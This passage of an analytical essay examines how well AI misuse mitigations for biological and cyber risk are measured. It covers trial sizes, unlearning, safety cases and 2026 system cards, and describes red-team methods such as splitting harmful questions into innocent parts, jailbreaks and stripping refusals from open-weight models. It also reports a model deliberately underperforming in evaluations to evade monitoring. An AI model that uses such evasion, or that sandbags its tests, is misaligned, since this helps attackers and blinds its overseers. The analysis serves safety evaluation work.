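people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. The one-sided test that Active Site used, which looks only for an improvement, would lower this to about 280. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is roughly what a rise from 6% to 12% would be. A trial of this size would probably miss a model that doubled novices' chances, and a developer could easily mistake the result for evidence of no uplift.

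Testing a mitigation could require far more people, because the mitigation can normally remove only the uplift the model gives. If 6% of novices succeed with the internet and a model multiplies this by 1.42, the rate rises to 8.5%. A mitigation that removed all the uplift would bring the rate back to 6%, and detecting that drop would take about 1,700 people per group. If the mitigation removed only half, the trial would need about 7,300 per group.

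The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR says most of the costs were fixed, but a trial more than 20 times as large would still be very expensive. The trial was also slow enough that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

A trial can be smaller if it measures something that more people achieve. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without models and 69% with them. If a mitigation removed that entire gain, a trial with about 200 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. A trial based on written virology questions would need only about 40 people per group if each person answered one question and a mitigation lowered the success rate from 27.7% to 5.1%. But it would show only that the mitigation made novices worse at answering questions, which the Active Site trial suggests may reveal little about their success in a laboratory.

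## How real help can survive a lower score

A mitigation can lower a model's benchmark score without changing an attacker's chances of success if equally good help is available elsewhere, or if the model still gives that help in a way the benchmark doesn't test. Researchers have measured parts of this problem, but almost never with people attempting a task, so claims that uplift survives a mitigation are mostly inferences.

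### The attacker's other means

Let m be an attacker's chance of success using the model, and o the best chance by any other means, including other AI models. An attacker who picks the better option succeeds with probability max(m, o), the larger of the two. The mitigation changes only m, so it reduces the attacker's chance of success by

$$\text{reduction} = \max(m_{\text{before}},\, o) - \max(m_{\text{after}},\, o)$$

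As an invented example, suppose a mitigation lowers m from 9% to 6%. If the attacker's other means offer 6%, the risk falls by three points. If another company's unmitigated model already offers 9%, the attacker switches to it and the risk doesn't fall at all:

$$\max(9, 6) - \max(6, 6) = 3, \qquad \max(9, 9) - \max(6, 9) = 0$$

If a slightly weaker rival offers 8%, the reduction is one point. A benchmark would show the same improvement in all three cases because it tests only the mitigated model.

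The formula assumes that attackers know their best option and use only that one. Some would give up after a few refusals instead of looking for another model, so the mitigation achieves more against them than the formula suggests. Others would combine several sources and do better than they could with any one source.

People also disagree about how large o is. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics argued that language models could not give attackers any knowledge that search engines didn't already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies that getting all the information synthesised on request is very different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. If he is right, a search engine is a poor substitute for a capable model, and the alternative that matters most is another capable model.

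Such alternatives are not far behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). SecureBio's estimate for biology was about four months. If these gaps carry over to an attacker's chance of success, a mitigation on a new closed model has its full effect for only a few months, until an open model offers what the closed one did before the mitigation. That delay has some value, but a benchmark score doesn't show that the benefit is temporary.

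Developers can compare a model with its alternatives before they release it. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described tests of a version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, that the company had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI compared this worst-case version with other open and closed models, and found that it did worse than the company's own closed model o3. The comparison with open models is more relevant to what an attacker could use instead, because o3 came with safeguards. Both comparisons date quickly, since every stronger open model improves the attacker's alternatives.

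### What changes when other developers act too

One reply is that o can fall if many developers adopt mitigations. Suppose two companies' models each give an attacker a 9% chance of success and everything else gives 6%. If only one company adds a mitigation, the attacker uses the other company's model and the risk stays at 9%. When the second company adds one too, the risk falls to 6%. Under the formula, the second company would get credit for the whole three-point drop, although it required both mitigations. Judging each mitigation by its separate effect therefore undervalues early steps towards a common standard.

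This is a good reply, but one capable model without safeguards is enough to keep o high. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, proposes nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks and finds that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Existing rules also have gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so wide adoption is probably better at slowing the rise of o than at lowering it.

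### Refusal without ignorance

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests and still know the answers. Ronchetti measured both refusal and knowledge in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026). He trained small open models to assign lower probability to passages about offensive hacking, while protecting their answers to harmless questions on related subjects.

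To do this, Ronchetti recorded a model's activations on the harmless questions and found the directions that account for 95% of their variation. If the columns of V are those directions and W is a layer's weights, the new weights are

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

If an activation h lies entirely in the protected directions, then VVᵀh = h, so the added term is zero and the layer's output stays the same. Training can only change how the layer handles the part of an activation that lies outside those directions.

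The main test used 519 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. The clearest results came from Qwen3.5-4B. The number of harmful requests it complied with fell from 93 (17.92%) to 8 (1.54%), a cut of 91.4%, and it still complied with every harmless request. But its accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% (980 correct) to 48.01% (954 correct). Its MMLU score also fell by about a point, so even the small loss on WMDP may have little to do with hacking.

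The size of the cut in compliance is somewhat uncertain, because Ronchetti elsewhere gives rates of 22.5% before and 3.9% after for what appears to be the same measurement, which would be a cut of 83%. The contrast with the WMDP score is large with either figure.

Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. The results for other models support this. SmolLM3-3B complied with 98.8% of the harmful requests before training and hardly changed afterwards, perhaps because it had so few refusals to strengthen. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, which looks more like general damage than precise removal of hacking knowledge.

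Łucki and colleagues had to work to recover hidden knowledge from unlearned models, but here an ordinary multiple-choice question reveals it. Ronchetti points out that someone who has narrowed a problem to a few possible answers could still ask the model to pick the right one. A novice often wouldn't have such a list.

The refusals were also less reliable than the main result suggests. When Ronchetti placed one harmless question and answer before each harmful request, the trained Qwen model complied 15.8% of the time, about ten times its rate for direct requests. The original model complied 37.4% of the time under the same conditions, so the training still helped.

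These experiments show that most of the tested knowledge survived and that some harmful compliance returned when the context changed, but they don't measure uplift. An attacker would meet more refusals than before, which might delay them by an hour or end the attempt. It would be a mistake to infer from the WMDP score that uplift is unchanged, or from the compliance rate that it fell by 91.4%.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

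A user can also divide a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report about people who used language models at every stage of fraudulent job applications. A request for help with a cover letter gives a model no reason to refuse.

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much a strong model with safeguards adds for an attacker who already has a weak model without them. For a set of tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

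$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. This is close to m − o, with the weak model standing in for all the attacker's other means.

Existing benchmarks were unsuitable for this. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of WMDP's questions without refusing, so those questions couldn't test whether an attack gets past refusals. HarmBench's requests on cybercrime and on chemical and biological weapons do provoke refusals. But most of the weaker models scored above 80% on them after a simple jailbreak, so an attacker would gain little by using a stronger model.

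The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous. They kept the ones that several strong models answered identically, that a safety-trained Claude model refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions survived. In the main experiment, the weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answered the parts it was willing to answer, and the weak model combined the answers. The table compares this with direct questions and with the most successful of four jailbreaks for each model:

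| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Dividing the questions made the most difference with the models that refused most often. GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks far better than the others, so a test limited to direct requests and jailbreaks would have ranked it the safest by a wide margin. With divided questions, it was still among the models that gave the least help, but it gave about as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

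The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift. The direct score is so low because refusals count as wrong answers. The weak model alone scores close to random guessing, which is 25% if the questions have four options, as WMDP's do. In that case, GPT-5's uplift is about 25 points by Brown and colleagues' formula. With 50 questions, sampling error could move a score near 50% by about 14 points in either direction.

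The choice of weak model matters even more. The answer key consists of the answers that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 agreed on, so these models get nearly everything right by construction. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 also have open weights and answered these questions without refusing. An attacker able to run either one would have an o close to 100% on this test and would gain nothing from GPT-5. The measured uplift applies to an attacker restricted to a much smaller model. Because the key rests on agreement alone and no expert checked it, some of the "correct" answers may also be shared mistakes.

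Even so, the experiment is good evidence that refusals can fail to keep information from a determined user. Brown and colleagues also tested whether dividing a question in itself improves a model's answers. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly, so the gain on the refused questions must come from getting around the refusals. The lower accuracy also means that safeguards have some effect even when an attacker evades them, because dividing the question loses part of the model's help.

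The researchers observed that models still gave correct benchmark answers after refusal training. Nobody in their study attempted a real task, so the effect on a person's chance of success is an inference, and the novices' comments on safeguards in Zhang and colleagues' study can't confirm it.

A filter that reads one request at a time has trouble detecting this kind of misuse. Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The standard Llama Guard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on divided questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

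Monitoring each user's most suspicious requests together worked better, raising the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the detector. But an attacker can still drive up false alarms by also asking many innocent questions. The method also depends on linking all of a person's requests, so it fails if the person spreads them across several companies. RAND proposes shared infrastructure to combine such signals from AI developers, DNA suppliers and other vendors, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*.

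### Open weights after release

A developer can measure an open-weight model's safeguards only as they are at release, because anyone with a copy can change the model afterwards. In an interview, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes a recent study in which her team tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. They found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra gives no figures, so it isn't clear how small the gap in capability was.

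Someone who removes the safeguards restores m in the formula to roughly its earlier value, so the benchmark result describes a version of the model that this person no longer uses. Modified copies are also easy to find. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models modified by one popular method to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The count doesn't show how capable those models are or how many people misuse them.

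Removing refusals doesn't always preserve a model's full capability. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that the process is uncertain for the largest models and in many cases can degrade them. Data filtering should hold up better than refusal training against this attack because it leaves less hazardous knowledge to release. However, O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed that a filtered model can still use a passage the attacker supplies.

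Open weights also remove the developer's oversight of how a model is used, a safeguard that no benchmark measures. Anthropic was able to discover that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and ban the accounts partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that this is much harder when people run a model on their own hardware. An attacker who fears discovery might therefore prefer a slightly weaker open model.

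Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path to making and releasing a weapon. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{usable information}) \times P(\text{completing the rest})$$

and that one attacker in 100 who has the information can complete the rest. If removing a model's refusals raises the chance of getting usable information from 30% to 90%, the chance of success rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. These invented figures triple the risk, but most attackers fail either way.

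The calculation would understate the change if the model also helped with later steps. In RAND's 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, Guerra defines bioweapons uplift as lowering technical, operational or motivational barriers. Benchmarks mostly cover the technical ones. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with sarin in Tokyo in 1995, and Transformer cites researcher David Manheim's view that the cult could have killed far more if its members had worked out how to release the sarin. Götting says this operational side is less well understood than laboratory work.

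RAND's team therefore observed capable models with removable safeguards, but the return of uplift is an inference. That inference is fairly safe wherever the modified model keeps its capability, because it is then nearly the same model as before the safeguards were added. How much uplift there was to restore is less certain. In August 2026, Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and she also says it is really hard to test the risk from end to end.

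Developers could at least report how their open models behave after modification, but evaluations suited to open weights are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

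## Evidence that supports stronger claims for a mitigation

To claim that a mitigation does more than lower a benchmark score, developers need an argument connecting their test results to the harm they hope to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute has set out steps for building one, and Clymer and colleagues have worked through an example that uses the hours a red team spends on jailbreaks to estimate risk. Those hours are measured, but most of the other numbers in the example are expert estimates. Developers' system cards from 2026 contain much more than benchmark scores, but Anthropic's human trials used a model without its safeguards, so they show how dangerous the model is without them but don't measure how much the safeguards reduce that danger.

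### From a requirement to a decision

In this literature, a safeguard is a mitigation that stops users from getting harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must do. For example, if a usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The requirement should also name the attackers and the assumptions. Developers then list the safeguards they plan to use, including those that keep attackers from accessing the system and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.

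Developers gather evidence only after this. The evidence can include results on existing datasets, red-teaming and automated attacks, and the Institute wants third parties either to produce it or to assess it. Developers should also plan regular re-tests, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, they explain in writing why all this satisfies the requirement, and share the explanation with outsiders for criticism.

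Starting from the requirement makes gaps easier to see. A developer who has to stop a novice with a month to work from getting help with a virus will soon notice that a HarmBench score is little evidence of having done so. But the five steps don't settle how much evidence is enough. A later post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, calls it an open problem which measure of a safeguard to use and what threshold to set on it for a given level of risk.

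The advocacy group CDT (2025) praises a similar emphasis on empirical evidence in draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The draft recommends that domain experts write threat profiles, design capability tests and carry out red-teaming.

### The example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and distinguishes two forms. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and a control case is an argument that controls prevent misuse of a capable model. Unlearning and data filtering are meant to make an inability case possible, while refusal training and filters need a control case.

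Clymer and colleagues, three of them at the Institute, wrote a control case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's model would give dangerous help if it had no safeguards, and users can reach it only through an interface. The developer has to defend the claim that the expected harm from the model stays below some threshold.

A developer can measure how much effort it takes to get around its safeguards. Experts on the threat write harmful requests for each stage of an attack, in the proportions an attacker would need, and keep them secret from the people who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. To make it likely that the red-teamers do at least as well as a real novice, the developer hires people skilled at jailbreaking, pays them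 for success and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. The red-teamers can also look for jailbreaks online, as an attacker would.

The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get around the ban to their score, because testers who kept losing their accounts would do little testing. A separate red team estimates that time by trying to get new accounts past identity checks. If a tester spends 10 hours on jailbreaks and earns two bans that would each take 15 hours to get around, the score is 40 hours. The developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours and also after every three fulfilled requests, because the experts estimate that a novice has no use for more than three answers a day. Without the second rule, a tester with a working jailbreak could run through the whole list in an afternoon.

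**Turning effort into the attacker's cost.** The developer combines and extrapolates the curves to get E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day. Then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. If p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, the model assumes that

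$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the mitigation. An attacker who needs 60 answers at three a day would finish in 20 days with the unprotected model. If evasion takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would otherwise have had after 20.

**Estimating uplift.** Many attackers would give up before day 60. Let f(t) describe how attackers differ in the time they will invest, a the number of attempts per year and D the damage from a success. The yearly risk and the uplift are then

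$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{uplift} = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

where R_none uses the chance of success without the assistant. (The paper's formula for R_none contains the curve for the unprotected model, evidently a misprint.)

In an invented example that counts successes and ignores damage, attackers make ten attempts a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the attacker finishes the work and no chance otherwise.

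| Situation | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 15% | 0.15 |

The safeguards cut uplift by 71%, from 0.35 to 0.10 successes a year. But if 30% of attackers, rather than 15%, would persist for 60 days, the safeguards would cut uplift by only 29%, to 0.25 successes a year, even though the red team's results would be the same.

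### Which inputs are measured

Only one of the seven inputs to this model, E(r), comes from a test of the safeguards. Even for E(r), the developer extrapolates the curves, and experts adjust for ways of evading bans that a red team can't legally try. Experts estimate two more inputs, p_pre(t) and Q, from the results of capability tests. They estimate the other four by judgement: the number of attempts, the damage per success, the time attackers will invest, and the chance of success without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

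The formulas can also overstate how well safeguards work. If evasion takes long enough, p_post falls close to zero and the uplift becomes negative, which would imply that releasing the assistant protects people by wasting attackers' time. This happens because the formulas assume that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unprotected model, however long it takes. A real attacker could stop using the assistant and go back to other means. Replacing p_post with the larger of p_post and p_none at every point would correct this.

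After release, the developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix or restrict the model within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work needed to cause harm. They concede that this argument is difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests.

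### Matching the claim to the evidence

Most developers won't build a full safety case for every mitigation, and they don't need one for a modest claim. The table gives the minimum evidence that would support each of four claims, based on the failures described in earlier sections.

| Claim | Threat model | Format | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuses these requests" | A user who sends the listed requests, with any listed jailbreaks | The fixed list with repeated attempts, plus harmless requests on the same subjects | An automated judge with error rates measured on this model's answers | The same model without the mitigation |
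| "Does not reveal this knowledge through the interface" | A persistent user without the weights, with a stated budget of time and money | Adaptive red-teaming on withheld questions, including follow-up and divided questions | Subject experts, or a key they have checked, scoring correctness | The same model without the mitigation, and a weaker unprotected model |
| "Lacks this knowledge" | Someone who has the weights and can train them further | Open or cloze questions, several recovery methods and a relearning curve | An expert-checked key | The original model, and a control that never learned the material |
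| "Gives a novice less practical help" | A novice with stated skills, time, money and other tools | A randomised trial on practical tasks | Assessors who check the work without knowing each person's group | Novices with the unmitigated model, and novices with existing tools only |

A developer can establish in a day or so that a model refuses the requests it was tested on, and publishing that result is fine. But readers would be mistaken to take it as a claim about all harmful requests.

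To test the claim about the interface, the judge has to score whether answers are correct, because an invented answer reveals no real information. The comparison includes a weaker unprotected model because some of the correct answers may come from that model.

Of the four claims, only "lacks this knowledge" is about the model's weights, so testing it has to include further training. Training a control without the hazardous texts is affordable for small research models but hardly for a frontier model. Frontier developers may have to settle for showing that further training on unrelated text does not restore the knowledge.

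Supporting the claim about novices requires a study with human participants. Two groups, one using the mitigated model and one using the unmitigated model, are enough to measure the mitigation's effect. A third group, using only existing tools, makes it possible to measure how much uplift the unmitigated model provides and how much remains after the mitigation. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* likewise compares AI help with tools such as internet search.

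### What developers published in 2026

Anthropic now releases the same model with and without certain safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that both have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. The card notes which version Anthropic used in each test. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes one model with two levels of safeguards.

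Pairs like this show how the classifiers change a score. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 does far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits. Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect the subject and pass the request to that model. An attacker whose request is detected in Anthropic's apps loses the newer model's advantage but can still get any help that Opus 4.8 doesn't refuse. Benchmark tasks presumably don't hide their purpose, so this result doesn't cover attackers who do. Anthropic tested that case separately with the UK AI Security Institute, a bug bounty, its own red team and other outside testers, and concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

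For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It finds this hard to answer with full confidence but treats the answer as yes. According to the card, Anthropic may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has mitigations for a model that crosses it. Treating the answer as yes is a sensible precaution, but it means that the claim of low risk depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

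The human studies mostly tested the unprotected model. Anthropic's red-teaming and uplift trials used a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual harmlessness safeguards. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. That control group was so small that one unusually able chemist could change the result. In another trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. Outside experts graded the trials, but the expert red-teamers graded the feasibility of their own scenarios. Because the participants had PhDs, these trials are more relevant to well-resourced attackers than to novices.

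A harmless exercise gave Anthropic its strongest signal about new kinds of biological weapon. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the ranking had been random, however, non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five:

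$$\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Graders also estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without it.

The judgement about the threshold draws on automated tests of what the model can do, as well as on the experts and the trials. For known biological weapons, Anthropic ran the Virology Capabilities Test, long virology tasks and a test of designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis screening. For new ones, it used two sequence-modelling tasks, one of which has results from 57 skilled human participants for comparison.

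For the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the model with its refusal training but without the production classifiers. OpenAI describes its full cyber defence as refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats, so these tests measure only part of it. They probably understate the strength of the safeguards an ordinary user would face, and they can't show whether the same attacks would defeat several layers.

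One test uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models generated the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which is a good check against overfitting. But OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models and expected those models to do worse, so some of Astra's lead over them may come from the choice of prompts.

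OpenAI's other jailbreak test is closer to what a persistent attacker does. The attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the test accounts for retries directly. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training. However, using the results in Clymer and colleagues' model would require converting attempts into hours of a novice's time, and automated attackers may be much better or worse at jailbreaking than a novice.

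Astra can also apply stricter refusals to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A benchmark run from an ordinary account would not test this safeguard.

### Weak estimates, secret tests and hazardous questions

Estimates of attacker effort are open to the objection that nobody knows how long real attackers will persist or how many there are. Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and that developers can choose pessimistic values. They admit that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Both points are fair, but the invented example above shows how much one guess can change the answer. The red-team measurements are more convincing as evidence for a narrower claim, such as that evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, which a developer can test without knowing how many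 attackers exist.

The safety case also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in use, and this premise has become weaker. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. OpenAI now reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only model sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on hazardous biology tasks, though the company thinks this made little difference to its conclusions. If a model held back in capability tests, p_pre would be too low, and the developer would underestimate the danger that the safeguards have to contain.

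Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities or test for them too little, and that readers mostly have to trust the developers. They accept that some secrecy prevents harm, but developers have also left out details that would help no attacker, such as who did the red-teaming and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic's June card addresses part of this complaint by naming outside testers and giving group sizes.

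Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, and Ho and Berg would put more trust in them. Government evaluators can also add knowledge that companies lack, such as the national security expertise that the UK AI Security Institute points to. But outside evaluators have often lacked access to new models before release, and they also withhold information. According to techUK (2024), the Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is still an improvement because the evaluator gains nothing from a successful launch.

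Direct tests also pose a problem because red-teamers given a realistic list of requests learn what an attacker should ask. Clymer and colleagues allow a lower-risk proxy if the developer can justify it, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse the proxy as thoroughly as the real requests. Even then, the safeguards may not protect equally well against both. A stronger justification would be for a few vetted experts to attack a small sample of the real requests and check that evading the safeguards takes about as long as it does for the proxy. Li and colleagues' 122 withheld questions served a similar purpose for WMDP.

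An outside evaluator could keep such a set permanently and give the developer only the results, which would protect against both leaks and overfitting. Repeated use would still make the set less useful. Clymer and colleagues point out that red-teamers who see the same requests in every round learn the answers, so they can recognize and correct the model's mistakes, which a novice can't. The evaluator would therefore have to keep paying experts to write new questions.
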